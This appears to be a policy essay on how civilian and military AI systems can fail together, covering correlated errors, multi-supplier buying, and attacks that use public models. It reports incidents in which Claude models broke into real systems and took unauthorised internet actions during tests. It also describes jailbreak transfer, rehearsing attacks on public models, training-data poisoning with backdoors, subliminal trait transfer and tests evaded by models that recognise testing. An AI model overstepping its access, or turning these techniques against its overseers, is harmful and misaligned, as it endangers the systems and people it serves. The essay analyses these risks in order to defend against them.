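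The civilian and military systems will fail at the same moment only if they share a fault and a trigger reaches both at once. The trigger could be a calendar date that the model mishandles, or a sudden world event that leads everyone to ask about the same thing. Most triggers reach the two systems at different times. Suppose one prompt in a million sets off a certain fault, and that the public sends ten million prompts a day while a military system receives ten thousand. The public will run into the fault about ten times a day and the military about once every hundred days, so the military may well take its first case for a one-off. If the trigger is something only soldiers ask about, the military will run into the fault first and the public may never see it.

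People can also take months to notice a failure that has already happened. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that the search missed another set in which the model had internet access. In August, staff gathering material for an outside reviewer found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Because Anthropic held the records, it could then search roughly 481 million transcripts, and it found no other incidents as serious. It cannot see the prompts on Claude Gov, so the government or its contractors would have to run any similar search there.

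### What the two sides can share

Whether a fault affects both civilian and military use depends on which part of the product it is in. The likely causes are factual errors, harmful dispositions, corrupted data and faults in the surrounding software.

Factual errors come mostly from general training, so any variant of a base model is likely to start with that model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that related models make the same factual errors. They also devised a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key, by pairing opposite claims, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they are both wrong about the same one. The Pentagon could run such a test on classified subjects without telling a supplier the right answers. The test would miss many errors, though, because two models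 that both accept the false claim and reject the true one contradict neither themselves nor each other. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers.

A harmful disposition is a tendency to act badly in certain situations, as opposed to a mistaken belief. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins partly to two of these: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both in its reports on earlier models, which suggests they can persist from one release to the next. A tendency that survives a new round of training could plausibly also survive adaptation for military use. This evidence is indirect, because no public test has compared these tendencies in Claude and Claude Gov.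 Anthropic changed the post-training for its military customers, so the tendencies could be weaker or stronger in Claude Gov.

Corrupted data includes mislabelled examples, garbled documents and text that someone has planted on purpose. If it enters general training, it affects every variant, because they are all built from the same trained model, but the public model is unaffected if the data enters only the military fine-tuning. There is no well-documented public case of accidental corruption that harmed a civilian and a military system together, so this group has the weakest evidence.

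Surrounding software means filters, monitors, settings and the computers that a model runs on. All four break-ins took place in test environments from the same outside partner. Each time, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. One supplier's mistake thus contributed to several incidents. Software faults can also last a long time. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. The gap led it to raise its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

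A gap like this affects a military system only if that system uses the same filter. Claude Gov has its own monitor, so the gap in the commercial filter would not have affected it. If OpenAI uses the same filters for its classified deployment as for ChatGPT, one fault could leave a gap in both, even if their underlying models were unrelated.

An incident can be caused by both the model and the way it was set up, and which of them gets the blame affects what the other side, civilian or military, should do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company by the campaigner Nathan Calvin. One concerns a letter to Congress, later walked back by Anthropic, that described the break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". On that account, a military user with a properly isolated network had little to learn from them. But if the model was also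 too willing to do harm for the sake of a task, there is reason to check every system built on the same base for the same tendency. Anthropic's later statements name both causes. A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute also supports those statements. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during testing there, and because the testers had given it access deliberately, a misconfiguration can't explain the incident.

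### A disposition that testing misses

Developers test models for harmful dispositions before release. If the tests miss one that comes from shared training, both the public product and the military variant can have it. How likely this is depends on how good the tests are, and outsiders have examined Anthropic's tests more closely than most developers'.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned, or to have broadly harmful aims or tendencies, without the company knowing. It bases this on experience with earlier models, the company's training methods and its tests. The report acknowledges that it could be wrong if models recognise tests more often than the company believes and behave better as a result, or if some harmful tendencies appear only in particular contexts and are harder to find than the company expects.

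In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed the argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

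Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed. The doubt about testing dates back to at least March, when METR (2026) questioned how sensitive Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 were, given that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested.

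METR assessed Anthropic's models in general and did not find a hidden disposition shared by a civilian and a military version. Its review is relevant here because Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. Repeating a test helps if the first run missed a problem by chance, but does little if the test can't detect that kind of problem. In that case, the testing itself becomes a common cause of failure in both versions.

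Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of releases have a defect and a round of testing catches it 80% of the time. If one round of testing serves both sides, 1% of releases will reach both with the defect undetected. If each side tests its own version, the figure falls to 0.2% when their methods are unrelated, but stays closer to 1% when they use the same methods.

The limited capability that reassured METR protects both civilian and military uses, but it will protect them less as models improve. A tendency that appears only in certain contexts is harder to classify. It could be present in both versions, stay hidden in ordinary conversation and emerge only in military work, which a company without access to classified tasks can imitate only roughly. The mission-like tests that the Pentagon and cloud companies run on each new Claude model probably offer the best chance of catching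 it. These tests are more independent of Anthropic's than a repeat of Anthropic's own would be, but the public does not know whether they check for harmful dispositions or mainly check that the model does its job.

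## Does buying from several companies prevent shared failures?

In September 2026 Emil Michael told reporters that, regardless of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, it had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". About 90% of the classified work had already moved to other suppliers, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month, Vincent reports. The work on Maven had moved months earlier.

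His argument was mostly about performance. He said the industry's lead changes every month, and asked what would have happened if the one model had been Gemini or another that had fallen behind. He also thought different models suit different missions. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. None of the remarks Vincent quotes is about errors the models might share.

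Buying from several companies clearly protects the Pentagon if it loses one of them. If a company goes bankrupt, falls behind or quarrels with the government, staff can switch to a model that officials have already approved. Switching is slow without approved alternatives. More than six months after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, about a tenth of the classified work still had to move.

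Buying from several companies also limits the damage from one defective release. Suppose again that one release in 20 is defective, an invented figure. If the Pentagon splits its work evenly among three unrelated suppliers, the chance that all of its work runs on defective releases falls from 5% to about one in 8,000, but the chance that at least some of its work is affected rises from 5% to 14%. The public also uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, so a defect in any of the three can still reach civilians and the military together. With more suppliers, such shared defects happen more often, but each affects less of the Pentagon's work.

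Unlike these two benefits, using one model to check another and switching to Gemini after ChatGPT fails at a task both depend on the models making different mistakes.

### Programmers who never met

Software engineers had the same hope decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification, and a computer runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, the majority will almost never be wrong. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass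 200 trial cases before all 27 ran on the same million random inputs.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight failed together on two inputs. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so a shared teacher could not explain them. One fault involved three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two can lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one programmer handled only one of these cases.

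Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend beyond the single application they tested. They concluded only that the method could be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed what they did.

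Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never meet can fail together. Imagine all the programs that people might write from one specification, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two programs are independent random picks from this population, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

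Probability that both fail = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate of shared failure expected if the systems failed independently. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It can't be negative, so separately developed systems can at best fail independently, and only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose, for example, that 1% of possible models fail on each task in 90% of cases, and 41% fail on each of the remaining tasks. The average failure rate is 5%, so if failures were independent, two models would both fail on 0.25% of tasks. They would actually both fail on 1.7%, nearly seven times as many. A backup model used after the first has failed would therefore also fail about a third of the time, rather than 5% of the time.

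When civilian and military users share a release, their joint failures rise because some releases are worse than others. With different suppliers, joint failures still rise because some tasks are harder than others, whichever supplier's model is used. Models from real suppliers may also fail together more often than models picked at random, because the suppliers train on much of the same public text and borrow each other's methods.

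*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the formula to versions that developers produce by different methods, and shows that using different methods lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance in the formula. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and a pair of programs, one from each method, fails together less often than if their failures were independent.

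### What the models get wrong together

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They had 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 trial cases. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. The specification asked for the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three. Programs written with different companies' tools shared this mistake, and of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different companies' tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

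Ron and colleagues then had every possible trio of programs vote. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, which they consider strong evidence for using several versions. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. The worst trios still failed 419 times, because two or three of their members shared the same error. Voting therefore protected far better against a single defective program than against a shared error. The accepted programs written with OpenAI's Codex never failed, so anyone who had known to choose Codex would not have needed a vote.

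The broadest comparison of written answers covers older models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. After adjusting for that, the study still found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors than less accurate ones did.

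That is awkward for a buyer who wants the best model from each supplier. However, the measure covers only questions that both models got wrong. Better models make fewer errors, so two strong models can agree more often when both are wrong and still be wrong together less often. The models tested, such as Llama 3.1, are also well behind those the Pentagon was adding in 2026.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them small or dated, on 224 programming contest problems. The stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The difference from Kim and colleagues' result may come from the measure, since this study counted failures on the same test even if the programs gave different wrong outputs. Voting among three programs from different models achieved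 only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 27% for three programs from the same model. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 more recent models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no router, vote or other method of picking among their answers could have got those problems right. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3% of problems. A buyer who relies on low correlations between pairs can therefore underestimate how often all the models fail at once.

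Chen explains the gap with a simple mixture. Suppose a share π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability α. The chance that all m models fail is:

π + (1 − π)αᵐ

Suppose a shared cause makes every model fail in 5% of cases (π), and in the remaining cases each model fails independently 10% of the time (α). One model then fails 14.5% of the time, and three fail together 5.1% of the time. Adding more models cannot bring the rate at which they all fail together below 5%.

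The 5.2% figure is based on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. The best single model missed 16.4% of the problems, so at least one other model was right on about two thirds of those it missed. Using several models could therefore help, but only if the user can tell which one is right. Chen tested four ways of choosing a model for each question in a different set, and none clearly beat always using the best model.

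Gorbett and colleagues also tested the advice to pair models from different families. With one classifier, this lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families. However, the study tested open models, not the commercial ones on GenAI.mil.

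### How many opinions are three models worth?

A standard formula turns correlation into a number of independent opinions. If n models make errors of similar size and the average correlation between any two is ρ, they are worth:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging estimates from n models divides the variance of the error by n if their errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, it divides the variance by the effective number of models. Three models count as three when the correlation, ρ, is 0, but only as one when ρ is 1. The effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, however many models a buyer adds.

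In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared each verdict with the majority view of 100 people. With an average correlation of 0.39, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used language models to check product labels for online shops, found that 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent ones. The correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

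The highest figure comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so their three forecasts were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77)).

| Study and task | Correlation between errors | Three models count as | Limit for any number of models |
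|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro: forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Chen: mixed exam questions, different families | 0.46 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Kohli: relations between sentences | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE*: product labels, different families | 0.34 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Gorbett and colleagues: false claims, different families | 0.26 or 0.35 | 2.0 or 1.8 | 3.8 or 2.9 |

The forecasting figure probably overstates how far the models share flaws. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every model's error on a question therefore includes the same outcome. If an event has a 50% chance of happening and three models correctly forecast 50%, all three will be off by 0.5 in the same direction. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research and may use a different measure.

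But some of the overlap was a real shared flaw. All three models overestimated the likelihood of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Three models with this bias could all give an analyst the same false warning of an attack, and their agreement would make the warning look more reliable than it is.

### From exam questions to military work

None of these studies tested military variants or classified tasks, and exam results could overstate or understate how often models fail together. Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, so models that make mistakes are more likely to choose the same one. They also hide joint failures, because in a large group of models one will often guess right. Chen asked the same 79 science questions with and without answer options. With the options, at least one model got each question right, but without them there were ten questions that every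 model got wrong. Military staff mostly want summaries, translations and plans, which are more like questions without options. However, a panel of five language models graded those free answers, so errors that the graders share could have affected the count.

Exam scores can also overstate a model's ability. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on expert-checked questions. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but none scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. The two scales are not directly comparable, but only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. Classified work could be harder still, because the facts may be missing from every supplier's training data. The models would then tend to fail on the same questions, though if they guessed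 differently, their disagreement would alert the analyst.

Some shared failures start in the models' input. In the repeated missile experiment, the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle, and some programs failed because they measured the angle differently from the reference program. A garbled intercept or an unclear order could cause the same error in every supplier's model.

Military adaptation might make the models' errors less alike, since each company does its own post-training. But the Pentagon may give the companies test data, and if they all tune their models to it, the models could end up with the same weaknesses.

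How staff use the models matters as much as how similar the models are. Michael described choosing a model to suit the mission. If one unit uses Grok for speed and another uses ChatGPT for analysis, the models rarely receive the same input, and neither is used to check the other. Correlated errors on identical questions then matter less than defective releases, and buying from several suppliers does protect against those.

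### Choosing models that fail differently

Rewording the prompt does little to make errors less alike. Nogueira and colleagues found almost no difference between programs produced with the same prompting style and those produced with different styles, while changing the model made a clear difference. Mixing models also works better when they are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three from the single best model, and the mixed trio was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average.

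A buyer could also choose models by how their developers made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) links estimated differences in how models were made to how often they fail together. Its main measure covers only questions that every model in a group got wrong, so it does not by itself show that a more diverse group gives more right answers.

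The theory of different methods suggests adding a check that isn't a language model, such as a human linguist, a conventional calculation program or an independent source of intelligence. The same tasks are less likely to be hard for these than for a second language model. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers don't rely on chance to avoid shared failures, but work out which failures could affect every copy and change the design to prevent them. In the missile experiment, a single test for the wrong-circle fault would have exposed it in every program that had it.

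The Pentagon could measure shared failures directly by testing all of its approved models on a sample of real tasks with known answers and counting how often they all fail on the same task. That rate puts a firm limit on how well any method of combining their answers can perform. Suppliers would not have to reveal anything about how they trained their models.

### The costs of more suppliers

Each added supplier means another series of releases to test. Giving three suppliers' releases the same tests as Claude's would roughly triple the work, and the 30-day rule leaves little time for it. If the testing budget stays the same, each release gets less testing, and more defective ones may get through. Each supplier also has its own staff, software and copies of the weights to protect, so attackers have more targets.

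Adding models can also make the answers worse. Chen formed every possible trio from 15 models and found that a majority vote did worse on average than the trio's best member. On hard questions, the gap was ten percentage points. Two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel of nine was right 77.7% of the time. A buyer who adds a poor model for variety may lose more accuracy than the variety is worth.

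Staff have to learn how each model behaves, and a lack of models may not be what limits their work. GenAI.mil already offered three suppliers' models when an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home got as much done as four hours on government systems. The official could not use GenAI.mil to build agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, or connect it to an email inbox, and approving a fourth supplier's model would not change that.

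## Can the public version be used to attack the military one?

Anyone with an internet connection can question ChatGPT, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can download Llama and take it apart. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf and colleagues argue that this freedom puts military systems at risk, because commercial models widen the ways into them. Their argument comes down to four steps:

1. An opponent can study the public model freely.
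2. Variants of a base model inherit its weaknesses.
3. The opponent can get inputs to the military system.
4. Public access to the model therefore makes the military system cheaper to attack.

They add that nobody can trace all the data and human labour that go into a commercial model, so an opponent might corrupt the model during training. They quote Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who saw "inherent security vulnerabilities" in commercial models and advised against using them in operations. The Pentagon has since put such models on its classified networks.

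### What an opponent can learn from the public model

An opponent can run a private copy of an open-weight model, try any number of inputs and watch what happens inside it, all without the supplier knowing. With a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT, the opponent can only send prompts and read the answers, and the supplier may notice the probing and close the account.

Closed weights are only a partial barrier, however. Khlaaf and colleagues cite research that recovered training data, or part of a model, from the model's answers alone. An opponent can also train another model to resemble the closed one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained three open models on other models' answers to 52,000 harmless requests. Each student model came to represent text more like its teacher, and attacks found using the student then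 worked on the teacher more often. The largest teacher had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that the Pentagon buys.

The opponent must also know which public model to study. The Pentagon announces its suppliers, and its 30-day target ties military releases to recent public ones. An opponent who didn't know the exact release on a classified network would still have few candidates to try.

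### Do variants inherit weaknesses?

Most research on this question concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested five fine-tuned versions of each of eight public models. Jailbreaks found in a version's own source model worked on it significantly more often than those from unrelated models. Further training on human preferences, a common way to teach models to refuse, lowered the success rate by only 5 to 13 percentage points. Their own defence made jailbreaks from the source model less likely to carry over, without making the versions less useful. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, which is small, and the researchers had full access to the source models' weights, which an opponent would not have for Claude.

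Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models from three families and measured how similarly each pair represented ordinary, harmless text. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. When they were less similar, it was only sometimes a good predictor. The link was stronger among the larger models. A military variant should be very similar to the public model it comes from, unless the adaptation changed it extensively, so both studies suggest that it would inherit many of the public model's weaknesses.

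A foreign army would gain more from a wrong answer that looks right, such as a summary that leaves out a troop movement, than from a jailbreak. The people who use an American military system are on the American side, and an opponent gains little if one of their analysts can get a forbidden answer. Claude Gov already refuses less than the commercial model.

Research on image recognition comes closer to this. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) made more than 20,000 comparisons of vision models fine-tuned from public ones. Attackers with only the public model's weights could make the fine-tuned model misjudge images far more reliably than attackers who could only query the fine-tuned model, and almost as reliably as attackers with full access to it. Fine-tuned language models might also inherit a susceptibility to misleading documents, but neither jailbreak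 study tested that.

Variants can also inherit faults in a model's files. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) followed one public model whose file could run unwanted code on a computer that loaded it. The model appeared in 449 software projects and had 24 fine-tuned descendants. Most of the descendants had never had a security scan, and several of those scanned triggered warnings. Testing a model's answers would not reveal a fault like this, so a military that downloads open weights also has to check the files.

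### Getting an input onto an isolated network

An opponent outside the classified network cannot type prompts into Claude Gov or read its answers, and so cannot attack it as a user.

An air gap does not keep out the opponent's words, because much intelligence work consists of reading what others have written. Khlaaf and colleagues describe a contractor, Primer Technologies, that advertised a platform for generating targeting reports from open-source intelligence, meaning publicly available material such as news and social media posts. They point out that misinformation campaigns and military deception already contaminate such material. A foreign army can choose what it posts online and, to some extent, what it lets others overhear. If analysts feed this material to a model, the opponent's text reaches the model without any network connection.

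The opponent still would not find out whether the text had worked. A public version helps most here, because the opponent can test attacks on it first. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker also had no contact with the fine-tuned model, yet jailbreaks developed on the public one often worked. Isolating the military model therefore makes attacks harder, but it also makes a public version more useful to the attacker.

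Isolation also keeps the opponent from choosing which documents an analyst submits, what the analyst asks about them or what hidden instructions the system adds. A manipulated model on an isolated network has no direct way to send secrets out. Nobody has published a test of how well these obstacles work on a real classified system, so this is the least certain step in the argument.

GenAI.mil is easier for an attacker to reach because it is unclassified and staff can give it documents from outside. It isn't connected to email inboxes, which frustrated one official, but this at least prevents a stranger from getting text to the model just by sending an email.

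### How much cheaper does an attack become?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one misleading document in 1,000 would fool the military model. An opponent who couldn't test documents beforehand would need about 1,000 attempts for one success, and the defenders might notice any of them. Now suppose the opponent first tests the documents on the public version and sends only those that fool it. If half of those also fool the military model, the opponent needs two attempts on average.

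If a blind attempt succeeds with probability q and a rehearsed one with probability t, rehearsal cuts the average number of attempts needed from 1/q to 1/t. This matters even if inheritance is weak. If one rehearsed document in 20 works, compared with one blind document in 1,000, the opponent needs an average of 20 attempts instead of 1,000.

The shared base accounts for only part of this reduction in attempts. If the military used a base model that nobody outside could examine, the opponent could still rehearse on other companies' public models. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks often carried over between unrelated models too. If a document that fools an unrelated public model has a one in four chance of fooling the military one, the opponent needs four attempts on average. In this example, public models cut the number of attempts from 1,000 to four, and a shared base cuts it further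 to two.

The experiments indicate that weaknesses often carry over between unrelated models, but less reliably than between a model and its own variants. Khlaaf and colleagues make a stronger claim than this evidence supports, writing that it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing foundation models. If that were true without exception, sharing a base would make little difference to security, which would weaken their own case for separate military models.

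### Corrupted training data

An opponent who can influence what a model learns can create weaknesses instead of searching for them. Companies train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Poisoning is the deliberate planting of harmful training data, and a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports what was then the largest experiment on poisoning during general training, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The backdoor did not take hold with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, even though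 the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

Researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set doesn't protect the model any better, and it gives attackers more places to hide those documents.

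The backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In smaller experiments, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and poisoned fine-tuning data made models comply with harmful requests they otherwise refused. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor planted in general training survives post-training. Continued training on clean data gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor, and the earlier studies they cite are inconclusive. They also did not test complex behaviour, such as causing harm only in a particular military situation, which might require many more poisoned documents. Their models were far smaller than today's commercial ones.

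If a backdoor did survive, a public model and its military variant could both have it. A separate military base model would be just as vulnerable if its developers trained it on the same web pages. The public version would also let the attacker check whether the poisoning had worked. Ordinary users would be unlikely to discover the backdoor, since the model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. Souly and colleagues note that defenders have the advantage of moving second, because developers can inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poisoned documents.

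Outsiders have less access to military fine-tuning data than to the web, but contractors often supply or label such data. Khlaaf and colleagues worry that a few of the people who write and rate training examples could introduce a weakness, by accident or on purpose. Military and safety-critical engineering normally requires a record of every part's origin, but commercial models come without one.

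### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Poisoned documents contain something an inspector could find, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a way for a trait to pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning.

The researchers told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and used the rest to fine-tune a "student" that started from the same base model. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in an open model, Qwen2.5.

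Cloud and colleagues also offered a mathematical explanation. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions a small step of training on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The explanation does not cover models with different starting weights, and the researchers found no transfer between such models.

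Later experiments partly relaxed that limit. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with small models whose exact history they knew. They counted a transfer only when a student favoured the animal more than every comparison model did.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students with a transfer | Typical (median) rise in the probability of naming the animal |
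|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but much less often and more weakly than between related ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between two larger models from different families.

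Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) called it fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone. In the paper's tests, the effect vanished when all the weights were retrained, and it usually faded when the student's instructions differed from those used in training. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected part of this by showing that full retraining can also pass on the trait if there is far more data. With only 25,800 number sequences, a fully retrained student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest add-on, trained on the same sequences, did so 87% of the time. More generally, methods that keep a model close to its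 starting point strengthened the effect. A supplier might choose such methods so that a military variant keeps the abilities of its base model.

Companies increasingly use models to write and filter training data. If a supplier used its public model to prepare material for the military variant, the variant could pick up the public model's traits, and people reading the material might not notice anything wrong. This process, called subliminal learning, happens most easily when two models share a base, as these would. The variant would already have any trait that was in the base model, so the added risk comes from traits that the public model picks up afterwards. Most of the experiments used harmless preferences for animals, although *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors passed in the same way. An opponent would still need a way to give the public model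 a harmful trait, so subliminal learning is better evidence that an existing fault could spread than that an outsider could get in.

### Does public exposure also protect?

Defenders can study a public model too. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written for the think tank CSIS, Dahlgren (2024) compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone can read. Versions of Linux run on US Army smartphones, Navy warships and missile-warning satellites. Dahlgren argues that open weights likewise let many outsiders test a model, which may uncover weaknesses sooner. The Pentagon can also run an open model on its own computers without vetting the company that made it. Dahlgren calls the evidence for these benefits preliminary.

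The comparison with Linux has limits. Programmers who find a fault in Linux can rewrite the faulty lines, but a model's weights are billions of numbers, and finding a weakness does not show how to remove it. Discovery also helps the military only if the finder reports the weakness and a fix reaches the military release. Heavy public use is a good way to reveal rare faults that people run into by accident, but it offers much less protection against an opponent who deliberately searches for a weakness and keeps it secret.

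Secrecy is an unreliable alternative. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised armies to use ciphers that would stay secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. A language model has no key to change after a leak, so if an opponent steals the weights of a secret military model, that version is as exposed as a public one. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model would still make errors and be open to attacks that extract information from its answers. However, an opponent would see few answers from a model on an isolated network. Secrecy can therefore delay an attack, which may be very useful if the military replaces its models every few months.

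### When both sides build on one open model

Opposing forces can use the same open-weight model. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming in airborne electronic warfare.

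Neither paper is evidence of a working military system. The ChatBIT researchers did not say whether the tool was in service, and they used only 100,000 records of military dialogue. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called that "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what it could have achieved.

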